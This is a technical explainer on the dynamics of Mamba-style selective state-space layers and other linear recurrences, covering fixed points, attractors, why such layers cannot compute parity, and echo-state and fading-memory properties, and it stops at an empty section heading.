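# Fixed points, attractors and bifurcations in Mamba and other input-dependent linear recurrences

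## Recurrent memory, attractors and the Mamba update

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. If x_t is the item at step t and h_t is the hidden state after that step, the network applies the rule h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t) at every step with the same trained weights. An earlier item can affect a later output only through h, so studying memory in such a network largely means studying how h changes as the rule repeats. Mathematicians call a repeating rule like this a dynamical system and describe its behavior in terms of fixed points, attractors and bifurcations.

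The first networks that researchers described in terms of fixed points, attractors and bifurcations had a state-dependent update, in which the effect of a small change in the state h depends on the current value of h. The usual example passes the state through a squashing function such as tanh. Mamba and its relatives instead multiply the old state by a factor and add a term, both computed from the current input alone. These layers are now widely used. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to large language models from NVIDIA, Tencent and others that combine layers of this family with attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer uses information from earlier tokens directly. Whether the older terms still fit these layers depends on how the terms are defined and on the exact form of the update.

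### Fixed points, attractors and bifurcations

An autonomous system applies the same rule at every step, h_t = F(h_(t-1)). A network that receives inputs is input-driven, meaning its rule changes with the input. Holding the input constant makes the network autonomous, so the textbook definitions apply.

A fixed point is a state p that the rule maps to itself, F(p) = p. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and return to after a small disturbance. It can be a single fixed point or a cycle of states that the system visits in turn. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it.

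We can test whether a fixed point p is an attractor using the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at p. A small displacement d from p becomes roughly J d one step later. An eigenvalue of J is a number λ for which some direction v satisfies J v = λ v, so a small displacement along v is multiplied by roughly λ at each step. If every eigenvalue has modulus (absolute value, or length if the number is complex) below one, all small displacements die out and p is an attractor. If any eigenvalue has modulus above one, p is unstable. If some eigenvalues have modulus above one and others below one, p is a saddle. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to a cycle by multiplying the Jacobians at its successive states.

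A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's long-run behaviour as one of its parameters varies continuously. For example, an attractor may appear, vanish, split or lose its stability. A small shift in an attractor's position is not by itself a bifurcation.

A network with one unit and one weight can show all of this. Its rule is h → tanh(w h), whose slope is w(1 − tanh²(w h)), which equals w at h = 0. When w is between 0 and 1, zero is the only fixed point and the slope there is below one. Every starting state then decays to zero, so the unit keeps no lasting memory of where it started.

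With w = 2 the slope at zero is 2, so zero is unstable. Two new fixed points lie near +0.957 and −0.957, where the slope is about 0.17. A unit that starts at 0.5 passes through 0.762, 0.909, 0.949 and 0.956 as it approaches the upper one. Every positive start leads to the upper fixed point, and every negative start leads to the lower one. Zero is the boundary between the two basins, so the sign of the state stores one bit.

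The slope of 0.17 also means that the unit corrects small errors. If noise displaces the state by 0.01 from its resting value, the error falls to about 0.0017 after one step and 0.0003 after two. A large enough input can still flip the bit. Suppose the unit rests at +0.957 and receives a pulse u for one step, so that the update for that step is h → tanh(2h + u). With u = −1, the state drops to 0.72 and then climbs back. With u = −3, it lands at −0.80, in the other basin, and settles at −0.957.

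The change from one attractor to two at w = 1 is called a pitchfork bifurcation. Just above w = 1, errors shrink slowly. At w = 1.1 the two attractors sit at about ±0.50 with a slope of 0.82, so each step removes about a fifth of a small error, compared with about five sixths at w = 2. At w = 1, zero still attracts, but so slowly that a state starting at 0.5 is still near 0.04 after a thousand steps. Negative weights can produce the other kind of attractor, a cycle. At w = −2 the state ends up alternating between +0.957 and −0.957, which is a cycle of length two.

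Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, built a practical network out of this unit. With no input, their cell follows h → c h + (1 − c) tanh(a h), where c lies between 0 and 1 and a between 0 and 2. The fixed points are those of tanh(a h) whatever c is, so a determines whether the cell has one attractor or two, and c sets how fast its state changes. They tested networks on reading a string of random numbers and reporting the first one at the end. At 600 steps, the GRU and the LSTM, two standard gated designs, had mean squared errors of 0.99 and 1.00, which is what guessing the average would give. The better of the two bistable designs had an error of 0.0005. Each figure comes from three runs, and the bistable cells differ from a GRU in more than their bistability, but the results fit the idea that attractors help to hold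 information for a long time.

### Attractors as an explanation of trained networks

Attractors do not have to be designed into a network. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) gives an example in which they arise through pitchfork and other bifurcations during learning. In a working network of a thousand units, the problem is how to find them.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) described what became a standard method for finding a recurrent network's fixed points. Their networks run in continuous time, with F(x) as the velocity of the state x, so a fixed point is where the velocity is zero. They defined q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else, and minimised it numerically from many starting states taken from the network's activity. This finds saddles as well as attractors, whereas running the network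 would find only the attractors. It also finds slow points, where the state moves so little that a linear approximation is still useful. At each point found, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian show which directions are stable.

Their best-known example is a three-bit memory. A network of 1,000 units received brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three input lines, and each of three outputs had to show the sign of the last pulse on its line. After training, a search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each setting of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between attractors. To check that the saddles mattered, Sussillo and Barak took one transition between two memories and increased the pulse size from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other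 attractor. The saddle plays the same role here as the repelling point at zero in the one-unit case.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) later used the same kind of search to compare many trained networks. For the three-bit task, it describes the same arrangement of eight stable fixed points, with saddles that route activity between them.

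Sussillo and Barak's second network produced a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input with 51 possible values. They searched for fixed points with the input held at one value at a time, and each fixed point existed only for the input value used to find it. Even in a nonlinear network, then, a fixed point depends on both the network and its input.

### The Mamba-1 update

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) builds on structured state-space models, which are sequence layers derived from the linear differential equation h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t). Choosing a step size Δ turns the equation into a recurrence. Earlier models of this type used the same coefficients at every position, a property called linear time-invariance.

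Fixed coefficients were a handicap on text because they let a layer count steps but not treat a filler token differently from one worth keeping. Gu and Dao tested this with selective copying, a task in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random intervals among filler. S4, a time-invariant layer, reached 18.3% accuracy, while the same architecture with input-dependent coefficients reached 97.0%. Gu and Dao called the input-dependent version a selective state-space model.

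A Mamba layer runs many channels side by side. At each step a short causal convolution, a weighted sum over the last few positions, and a nonlinear activation prepare the signal. Let v_t be the resulting vector over all channels and u_t its entry for one channel. That channel has a hidden state of N numbers, with N = 16 in the released models. Each step begins with the coefficients:

Δ_t = softplus(linear map of v_t, plus a bias), B_t = linear map of v_t, C_t = linear map of v_t

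Softplus is the function log(1 + e^z), which turns any number into a positive one. B_t and C_t have N entries each. Every one of the N state numbers then follows its own recurrence:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t u_t

Here A is a negative number, learned separately for each state number and fixed after training. The factor exp(Δ_t A), called the transition, always lies strictly between 0 and 1 because Δ_t is positive and A is negative. The channel's output is the sum of the N state numbers weighted by C_t, plus a multiple of u_t. An output gate computed from the same token then scales the result.

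A larger step size Δ_t makes the update erase more of the old state and write more of the current input. Gu and Dao's defaults initialize A to −1, −2, −3 and so on across the components of the state, and set the bias so that Δ begins between 0.001 and 0.1. At Δ = 0.01, the component with A = −1 keeps 99.0% of its value per step and takes 69 steps to lose half of it. The component with A = −16 keeps 85% per step and loses half in just over four steps. If a token raises Δ to 5, even the component with A = −1 loses over 99% of its value in a single step.

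The write term has two versions in the literature. Gu and Dao's text uses the zero-order hold, a rule from control engineering that treats the input as constant during the step, and *Geometric SSM* (2025) does the same. This rule gives B_t u_t the coefficient (exp(Δ_t A) − 1)/A. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses plain Δ_t instead, and they derive it as an approximation they call exponential-Euler. The coefficients are close for small steps but not for large ones. With A = −1, they are 0.00995 and 0.01 at Δ = 0.01, and 0.993 and 5 at Δ = 5. Both versions have the same transition, so statements about forgetting apply to both, but exact statements about the value written do not. The equations here use Δ_t, as the code does.

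### What Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 change

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified the transition to make the layer faster on modern hardware. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads of 64 or 128, and each head has one A and a single decay α_t = exp(Δ_t A). With 64 channels and N = 128, this decay multiplies all 8,192 numbers in the head's state. In Mamba-1, the numbers within a channel decay at different rates, so their proportions change as an old state fades. Mamba-2's shared decay preserves those proportions. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) describes this geometrically as a transition that changes the state's length but preserves its direction.

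Mamba-3 groups the components of the state into pairs and multiplies each pair by α_t R_t, where R_t rotates the pair through an angle that depends on the input. If nothing new is written to the state and the coefficients stay constant, each pair spirals towards zero instead of decaying along a straight line. Lahoti and colleagues introduced the rotation for state tracking, which means following a finite-state machine, such as a parity counter, as its state changes. They also made A depend on the input and split the write between the current input and the previous one, in proportions λ_t and 1 − λ_t that the layer computes at each step.

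In practice, the code applies the accumulated rotations to B and C instead of rotating the state, so the stored state keeps the plain decay α_t. The outputs are identical because the two descriptions differ only by an input-dependent rotation of coordinates. Anyone reading states from a running Mamba-3 model needs to know which coordinates those states are in.

Other layers have the same form. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write the whole family as H_t = A(x_t) H_(t-1) + B(x_t), followed by a nonlinear readout. Gated linear attention has a separate input-dependent decay for each row of its state. DeltaNet has a non-diagonal transition that, for a key vector k_t of length one, shrinks the state along k_t and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged.

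| Layer | Transition | Write term |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | exp(Δ_t A), one A per state number | Δ_t B_t u_t |
| Mamba-2 | α_t = exp(Δ_t A), one per head | Δ_t B_t u_t |
| Mamba-3 | α_t R_t, decay times rotation | λ_t Δ_t B_t u_t + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t R_t B_(t-1) u_(t-1) |
| Gated linear attention | diagonal matrix of input-dependent decays | k_t v_tᵀ |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | β_t k_t v_tᵀ |

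In the last two rows, v_t is a value vector to be stored under the key k_t, and β_t is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the input.

### What kind of system the layer is

Every update in the table has the affine form h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + b_t, where A_t and b_t may depend on the input but not on h. The literature calls these layers linear recurrences, although a strictly linear update would have b_t = 0.

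If the input sequence is fixed, all the A_t and b_t are known, and the layer is a linear time-varying system. The state after T steps is the product A_T ⋯ A_1 applied to the starting state, plus a sum of past writes, each multiplied by the transitions that came after it. This follows from algebra and holds for any trained weights. Gu and Dao describe the move from S4 to Mamba as a change from time-invariant to time-varying in this sense, and *When control meets large language models* (2026) treats the layer the same way.

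If the input is not fixed in advance, we must specify which values the coefficients can take. The first layer of a language model differs from later layers because its inputs are token embeddings, one fixed vector per vocabulary token. The short convolution makes the coefficients at each step depend on the last few tokens, which have finitely many combinations. Each combination selects one affine map, or mode. A system that picks its map at each step from a finite set is called a switched linear system. Grazzi and colleagues use this picture when they treat one layer over a finite alphabet as an automaton with an affine map for every symbol. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of four positions allow about 6 × 10^18 modes. Not every mode can follow every other, because successive windows share all but one of their tokens. A theorem that assumes arbitrary switching therefore covers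 mode sequences that cannot occur in the layer.

Deeper layers take their inputs from the layers below, whose outputs depend on all the preceding text. No finite list of modes covers these inputs, so it is more natural to let the coefficients vary over a continuous range. Control engineers call a system linear parameter-varying (LPV) if it is linear in its state and its matrices depend on a changing parameter. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) classifies selective layers this way, with the layer's input as the parameter. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, prefers "quasi-LPV" and adds that the layer is linear time-varying along each trajectory it follows.

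Theorems stated under these names may not apply to Mamba. For example, in *Stability of input-output maps and their minimal realizations*, Petreczky, Ortega and colleagues (2026) prove results for parameter-varying systems whose matrices are affine functions of the parameter. Mamba does not meet that condition if the parameter is the layer's input, because its transition depends on the input through a softplus and an exponential. The Mamba update does belong to their broader class of state-affine systems, which have one matrix and one vector for each possible input, with no restriction on how these depend on the input.

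The layer is still not a linear function of its input, because the input enters through Δ_t, B_t and C_t as well as through u_t, and these multiply one another. In a single channel that starts from zero, with Δ = softplus(u) and B = u, an input of 1 adds 1.31 to the state and an input of 2 adds 8.51, so doubling the input multiplies the result by about 6.5. Doubling the starting state exactly doubles its contribution at every later step.

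Older gated networks such as the GRU are nonlinear in their previous state in two ways. A GRU multiplies its old state by a gate between 0 and 1, as Mamba does, but it computes the gate from the previous hidden state as well as the input. It also passes the state through a tanh. Removing the tanh and the gate's dependence on the state makes the recurrence affine in the state. In the tanh unit with w = 2, the slope of the update is 2 at zero and 0.17 at the two attractors. In a Mamba-1 channel, the slope for each state number at a given step is exp(Δ_t A) at every value of h.

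## Fixed points when the input is held constant

Suppose the first layer of a Mamba model reads the same token over and over. From the fourth copy on, the short convolution covers nothing but copies of that token, and Δ, B and C stop changing. Mamba-3, as *TIDES* (2026) notes, drops the convolution. Its write term looks back one token, so its coefficients stop changing after two copies. In either case the layer now applies one rule at every step. In Mamba-1, each state number follows

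h → a h + b, with a = exp(ΔA) and b = ΔBu.

The layer has become an autonomous system, and "fixed point" has its ordinary meaning.

### How many fixed points an affine map can have

When the input is held constant, the update of the whole state is F(h) = Mh + b, where M is the transition matrix. A state p is a fixed point when (I − M)p = b, where I is the identity matrix. If 1 is not an eigenvalue of M, then I − M is invertible and the update has exactly one fixed point.

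Now suppose F has two different fixed points, p and q. Subtracting p = Mp + b from q = Mq + b gives M(q − p) = q − p. Then for any number s,

F(p + s(q − p)) = F(p) + sM(q − p) = p + s(q − p),

so every point on the line through p and q is fixed as well. Three fixed points that do not lie on one line bring a whole plane with them. An affine map therefore has no fixed point, exactly one, or a whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set of them. It never has two isolated ones. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove an equivalent statement: an affine map that fixes several states acts as the identity along all the directions between them.

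This makes bistability impossible, because a fixed point on a line of fixed points is not an attractor. After a disturbance along the line, the state does not return. Attracting cycles of two or more states are also impossible, because each state in a cycle of length k is a fixed point of F applied k times. That map is also affine, so these states lie on a line of fixed points too and cannot attract. An affine update with its input held constant therefore cannot reproduce the two attractors of the tanh unit with w = 2 or the attracting cycle of the one with w = −2.

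If every eigenvalue of M has modulus below one, the single fixed point h* is an attractor. After t steps, the state differs from h* by M^t(h_0 − h*), which tends to zero from any starting state. The basin of attraction is therefore the entire state space, with no basin boundaries or saddle points.

DeltaNet has many fixed points when its input is held constant. If every token has key k and value v, the fixed points are all the states H with kᵀH = vᵀ, which are the states where looking up k returns v. Each step removes a fraction β of the error in that lookup and leaves anything stored under keys perpendicular to k unchanged.

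### One state number at a time

For a single number the equation h = ah + b gives h* = b/(1 − a), provided a is not 1. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, list everything that can happen, allowing a and b to be complex:

| Multiplier a | Fixed points | Behaviour of the state |
|---|---|---|
| modulus below 1 | one | approaches it from every start |
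| modulus 1, but not 1 itself | one | circles it at a constant distance, or alternates around it if a = −1 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | every point | stays where it is |
| a = 1, b not 0 | none | moves by b at every step |
| modulus above 1 | one | moves away, unless it starts there |

When M is diagonal, this applies to each coordinate of the state separately. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, every a lies strictly between 0 and 1, so only the top row applies. For each token, each coordinate has one fixed point and moves steadily toward it without crossing it.

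Mamba-3 also has a single attracting fixed point, but its rotations make the state spiral toward it. In the rotating coordinates that the code uses, the state ends up circling at a constant radius if the rotation angle is not zero, but the output still settles.

### What the step size does to the fixed point

Under the zero-order hold, the exact rule in Gu and Dao's text, the write term is b = (exp(ΔA) − 1)Bu/A. Since A is negative, this equals (1 − a)Bu/|A|. Dividing by 1 − a leaves

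h* = Bu/|A|.

The fixed point does not depend on the step size Δ, because the exact rule samples the solution of h′ = Ah + Bu at intervals of Δ, and the sampling interval does not change where that solution comes to rest. The step size does set the speed of approach, since each step leaves a fraction exp(−Δ|A|) of the remaining gap.

The simplified write term in the released code changes the fixed point to h* = ΔBu/(1 − exp(−Δ|A|)), which depends on Δ. The table gives the fixed point for |A| = 1 and Bu = 1. It also includes the Mamba-3 rule without rotation, with the write split evenly between the current and previous inputs.

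| Δ | Gap left after one step | h*, exact rule | h*, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 code | h*, Mamba-3 rule, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1 | 1.005 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 1 | 1.05 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 1 | 1.58 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1 | 5.03 | 2.53 |

The discrepancy depends on the product Δ|A|, so it can be large even when Δ is small. At Δ = 0.1, the top of the default starting range, the component with A = −16 settles at about twice the exact value. The Mamba-3 column is closer to the exact rule, but a trained Mamba-3 may not keep λ near one half. Lahoti and colleagues found that the model performed better when they left λ unconstrained. The number of fixed points is unaffected because it depends only on the transition.

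### A repeated word gives one periodic orbit

The same reasoning applies when the input repeats a sequence of tokens, called a word. Composing affine maps gives another affine map, so reading the word once maps h to M_w h + b_w. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, each diagonal entry of M_w is a product of numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The word map therefore has one fixed point, which attracts every state.

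As a word repeats, the state still changes at each token within it. Suppose token 0 applies h → 0.9h and token 1 applies h → 0.5h + 1. Reading the word 01 then applies h → 0.45h + 1, whose fixed point is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. From there, token 0 takes the state to 1.64 and token 1 returns it to 1.82. Every starting state converges to this two-value orbit. The input drives this oscillation, whereas the tanh unit at w = −2 cycles without input. Once on the orbit, the state depends on the position within the word but not on how many times the word has occurred.

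### How a whole stack settles

Even when the model's input is constant, a deeper layer's input keeps changing while the layer below it settles. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) handles this by induction over the layers. When one token repeats, the first layer's output converges. The second layer's coefficients are continuous functions of that output, so they converge to limits a and b.

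In Mamba the limit a is still below 1, so the second layer's state converges to b/(1 − a). The difference e_t between the state and b/(1 − a) equals a_t e_(t-1) plus a remainder that goes to zero as the coefficients converge. Multiplying by a_t keeps shrinking the old error, so e_t also goes to zero. The same argument applies to every later layer.

A purely recurrent Mamba stack therefore has one resting state for each token, whatever text came before. This does not follow from the affine algebra alone, because the state of one layer affects the multipliers in the next, so the stack as a whole is not affine. The stack cannot be bistable because no layer's state depends on the layers above it.

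Once the stack has settled at its fixed point, another copy of the token doesn't change its state, so no readout can recover how many copies it has processed. Settling may take a long time if Δ is tiny. With |A| = 1 and Δ = 0.001, half the initial distance to the fixed point remains after 693 steps.

### Why such layers cannot compute parity

The parity of a bit string is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. A two-state machine can compute parity by switching state at every 1. On the string 111…, the correct answer alternates forever between odd and even, but a Mamba stack settles to a fixed point.

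Sarrof and colleagues prove that no stack of diagonal layers with nonnegative multipliers can recognise parity at arbitrary length in finite precision. Grazzi and colleagues extend the result to non-diagonal transitions, showing that a finite stack can solve parity only if some layer's transition has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. This rules out Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and standard DeltaNet.

If the state is a single number and a is nonnegative, the state cannot alternate on a string of ones. When a ≠ 1, the state after t steps is h* + a^t(h_0 − h*). Since a^t never changes sign, the state stays on one side of h* and moves steadily towards it or away from it. When a = 1, the state stays constant or drifts in one direction.

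Rounding then gives odd and even lengths the same state. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a state that starts at zero runs through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 towards 2. If the computer rounds to eight binary digits after the point by the usual rule, the state reaches exactly 2 at the tenth step and stays there. Ten ones and eleven ones therefore leave the same state, so any readout must give the same answer for both.

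With a non-diagonal transition, the state is a sum of terms of the form k^m λ^k, where k is the number of ones read so far and λ is an eigenvalue. The sum may rise and fall at first, but the fastest-growing term eventually dominates, and that term keeps its sign if λ is nonnegative. Grazzi and colleagues use this to show that the rounded state becomes constant. With a negative eigenvalue, the state can settle on different values for odd and even steps, which removes the obstacle to tracking whether k is odd or even.

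Once the first layer's rounded output is constant, the second layer has a constant input, so the proof repeats the argument for each layer in turn. Sarrof and colleagues also allow for states that grow without limit. In their model, as in real ones, a normalisation step divides the layer's vector by its overall size. The fastest-growing entries then converge to finite values and the rest go to zero, so the next layer's input still settles.

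### What finite precision assumes

The theorem would be false without a limit on precision. In the example with a = 0.5, the exact state after t steps is 2 − 2^(1−t), which is different for every t, so a readout with unlimited precision could recover t and report whether it is even. Contraction brings the states closer together, but they become equal only when they are rounded.

A counter is a less artificial way around the theorem. If a = 1 and each 1 in the input adds 1 to the state, the state holds the exact number of ones, and the readout only has to compute the remainder after division by two. Grazzi and colleagues point out that the counter needs about log₂(t + 1) bits after t steps, which eventually exceeds any fixed number format. They also note that the remainder function is hard for a network to learn because it is periodic and jumps between values.

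The proofs rule out the counter in different ways. Grazzi and colleagues assume that every stored number comes from one finite set, which does not grow with the input, so the count eventually exceeds the largest number in the set. They also simplify the arithmetic by computing matrix products exactly and rounding afterwards. Sarrof and colleagues allow unlimited digits before the point and a fixed number after it, so their counter never overflows. It fails because the normalisation turns the growing count into a ratio that converges. Their impossibility result also holds if the digits before the point are limited.

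Fixed precision is a realistic assumption for a model that runs in a standard number format. But the theorem doesn't rule out a layer that computes parity correctly on strings of a few hundred bits, because the state can take much longer than that to converge. With a = 0.99, the gap to the fixed point takes more than 1,600 steps to shrink by a factor of 2^24, which is roughly the relative precision of a 32-bit floating-point number.

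### Other strings that defeat these layers

Like 111…, the string 010101… is a difficult input. Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* that the right answer flips with each repetition of 01, while the state at the end of each repetition converges. Sarrof and colleagues prove more generally that layers with nonnegative multipliers can model a regular language (one that a finite-state machine can recognise) exactly when recognising it requires no counting modulo a number.

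A time-invariant layer such as S4D can have a multiplier of −1, so its state alternates on the input 111… and it computes the parity of that string correctly. Khavari and colleagues prove that a stack of S4D and Mamba layers still cannot solve parity, assuming that the angle of each S4D multiplier is a rational fraction of a full turn. Under that assumption, there is a length W at which every S4D multiplier, raised to the power W, is real and nonnegative. If the input repeats a word made of a 1 followed by W − 1 zeros, the state of every layer at the end of each word converges, even though each word adds a single 1 and flips the parity. Solving parity therefore requires a negative or complex multiplier that depends on the input.

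Liang and Song report parity scores that fit this conclusion. Mamba-2 scored 3.9%, Mamba-3 without rotation scored 3.0%, Mamba-3 with a fixed rotation scored 4.1%, and the full Mamba-3, whose rotation depends on the input, scored 100%.

### What trained models do

Khavari and colleagues trained a two-layer Mamba on parity with strings of length 8. It reached 100% accuracy in training but only about 50%, or chance, on longer strings of up to 10,000 bits. An ordinary nonlinear recurrent network stayed at 100%. Sarrof and colleagues trained on lengths up to 50. Their best Mamba had three layers and scored 91% on new strings in that range and 17% on lengths 51 to 100. They tried up to 12 layers on the tasks where Mamba performed poorly, with little or no improvement.

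These failures occur at much shorter lengths than the theorem requires, since fixed precision alone need not cause failure at 100 bits. More likely, training found a solution that works only at the lengths used in training. The theorem does imply, however, that no choice of weights would have worked at every length.

In a different task, Khavari and colleagues gave models a signal that switched on for exactly 10 steps at a time, and Mamba learned to predict when it would switch off. They had no explanation for this. The layer may have used its distance from the fixed point as a clock, in which case the state would be useful while it was still settling. But a clock of that kind should also have predicted a switch-off after 10 steps when they kept the signal on for 20, and Mamba did not predict one. S4D's output did switch off after 10 steps, then switched on again.

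## Attractors when the input keeps changing

In ordinary text the token changes at almost every step, and each token has its own fixed point, so the state of a selective layer keeps moving. In the earlier example, token 0 applies h → 0.9h and token 1 applies h → 0.5h + 1. If the text is 10110, a state that starts at 0 passes through 1, 0.9, 1.45, 1.73 and 1.55, and a state that starts at 10 passes through 6, 5.4, 3.7, 2.85 and 2.57. Neither settles, but the gap between them falls from 10 to about 1. If the text goes on long enough, the two states end up on practically the same path, which depends on the text.

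In the theory of input-driven systems, this path replaces the attracting fixed point. It is a sequence of states, one for each time step, defined for a particular input sequence.

### Forward and pullback attraction

Trajectories can approach a moving path in two senses. In forward attraction, two trajectories start at the same time from different states, and the gap between them shrinks to zero as the text continues. In pullback attraction, the gap at a fixed present moment shrinks to zero as the starting time moves further into the past. The two conditions are the same in an autonomous system, where only the number of elapsed steps matters.

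*The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) uses an example from Kloeden and colleagues in which the pullback attractor does not attract states forward in time. A single unit follows x → tanh(u x/(1 + |x|)), whose slope at zero is u. The input u is 2/3 before time 0 and 1.5 from then on. A state that started long ago has decayed almost to zero by time 0, which makes zero the pullback attractor. From time 0 on, the slope exceeds one, so zero repels nearby states, and every nonzero state approaches one of two nonzero values.

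A Mamba multiplier cannot exceed one, but a milder mismatch between pullback and forward attraction is still possible. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 up to time 0 and 1 − 1/(t + 1)² at each later time t. The effect of a gap at any fixed time tends to zero as the gap's starting time moves further into the past, so pullback attraction holds. The multipliers after time 0 are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product tends to 1/2. Any gap present at time 0 therefore shrinks only towards half its size, and forward attraction fails. A Mamba channel would need step sizes that shrink towards zero as the text goes on to behave like this.

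A language model reads onward from a first token, so forward attraction is usually the practical question. Pullback attraction is useful because it can single out one path when many trajectories merge forward in time and none of them is special. It does this by taking the limit as the starting time goes to the infinite past.

### Echo states, forgetting and fading memory

The echo state property comes from research on echo state networks, in which training adjusts only the output layer and leaves the recurrent weights at their random starting values. A network has this property if each input history is compatible with exactly one history of states, so that the present state is an "echo" of the input.

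State forgetting means that trajectories from any two starting states merge when the network reads the same input from each. Input forgetting means that when two different texts are followed by the same continuation, the states they produce merge as the network reads that continuation.

Fading memory means that the present state changes little if we alter recent inputs slightly, or inputs in the distant past by any amount. Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *State-space fading memory* with two identical electronic devices whose input currents differ until some moment and are the same afterwards. The devices' voltages still differ at that moment and then gradually converge.

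*Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) expresses these notions in common terms. Let D(t, s) be the distance at time t between two trajectories that start at time s from states h and h′ and receive the same input. A trajectory is complete if it extends infinitely far into the past, and a state is reachable if it lies on a complete trajectory for some input.

| Property | Formal condition |
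|---|---|
| State forgetting (forward attraction) | for every input and all h, h′: D(t, s) → 0 as t → ∞ with s fixed |
| Shifted state forgetting (pullback attraction) | for every input and all h, h′: D(t, s) → 0 as s → −∞ with t fixed |
| Input forgetting | the forward condition, for reachable h and h′ only |
| Echo state property | every input history has exactly one complete trajectory |
| Fading memory | the echo state property holds, and for every input history and every ε > 0 there are N and δ such that any history within δ of it over the last N steps gives a present state within ε |

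Bainier and colleagues make the rate of fading explicit with a memory kernel, a weight that falls to zero as an input difference gets older. They show that their definition is close to the one Boyd and Chua introduced in 1985. It differs mainly in requiring uniform continuity.

Researchers have often used these terms interchangeably. Ortega and Rossmannek show that this is safe only under extra conditions, mostly compactness, which for a set of state vectors means being closed and bounded. If the states come from a compact set and the set of allowed state histories is closed, the echo state property implies both fading memory and pullback attraction. Forward attraction also requires the set of allowed input sequences to be compact.

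The example from Kloeden and colleagues shows why the condition on inputs matters. Its states stay between −1 and 1, and its input has only one complete trajectory, yet forward attraction fails. As we start that input later and later, the resulting sequences approach a constant input of 1.5, which has several complete trajectories. A compact set of inputs containing these sequences would also have to include that limit, so the echo state property would fail.

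Even on a compact state space, all trajectories can approach each other without the echo state property holding. Ortega and Rossmannek take the interval from 0 to 1, glue its ends together into a circle, and apply x → x² at every step. Every state tends to the glued point, so any two trajectories approach each other. But the map is invertible, so every state also has a complete past. There is therefore more than one complete trajectory, and the echo state property fails. This is possible because states just below 1 can take arbitrarily long to converge. A state at 0.999999, for example, needs 20 steps to fall below one half. If pullback convergence is uniform over starting states, an input can have at most one complete trajectory, and compactness guarantees that one exists.

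The state space of an affine layer is unbounded, and so not compact. The map h → h/2, for example, has a complete trajectory h_t = c/2^t for every number c. All except the one with c = 0 grow without limit as we follow them into the past, so the echo state property holds only if we restrict attention to bounded trajectories. Suppose every transition multiplies distances by at most ρ < 1 and no write is larger than β. Then the states no larger than β/(1 − ρ) form a compact region that no trajectory leaves. Such ρ and β exist for the first layer of Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, which has finitely many modes, and for deeper layers when normalisation keeps their inputs bounded.

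### One attracting response or none

Let h and h′ be two trajectories of an affine layer that receive the same input. At each step the layer adds the same write b_t to both, so the write cancels when we subtract:

h_t − h′_t = A_t (h_(t-1) − h′_(t-1)).

Applying this repeatedly gives

h_t − h′_t = P_t (h_0 − h′_0), with P_t = A_t ⋯ A_1.

The product P_t depends on the input but not on either state, so a gap of a given size and direction evolves the same way wherever the two states lie.

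Suppose a trajectory attracts every other trajectory that starts within some small distance r of it. Let d be a displacement of any size. For small enough ε > 0, the displacement εd is shorter than r, so P_t(εd) tends to zero. Since P_t(εd) = εP_t d, P_t d also tends to zero. All trajectories under this input therefore converge to one another, however far apart they start.

An input sequence therefore has at most one attracting response, up to differences that vanish over time. This follows algebraically from the affine update and holds for any trained weights. The affine update also rules out the behaviour of the squaring map on a circle, because when P_t tends to zero, all starting states in a bounded region converge at a common rate.

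We can write the attracting path down. If the contraction is uniform and the writes are bounded, taking the start into the infinite past gives

h_t = b_t + A_t b_(t-1) + A_t A_(t-1) b_(t-2) + …

A layer that starts from zero at the first token computes exactly this sum, cut off at that token.

There is no attracting response if some gap between trajectories never shrinks to zero. In Mamba-1, P_t multiplies each number in the state by exp(−|A|S), where S is the sum of the step sizes so far. The gap shrinks to zero only if S grows without limit, as it does whenever the step sizes stay above some positive value. In DeltaNet, differences along a direction perpendicular to every key in the text never shrink, so no trajectory is attracting.

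The layer-by-layer argument for a repeated token also works when the tokens vary. If two copies of a purely recurrent Mamba stack start from different states and read the same text, their states converge to each other one layer at a time. Unlike the one-layer result, this depends on the transitions staying below some ρ < 1.

### Networks with several attracting responses

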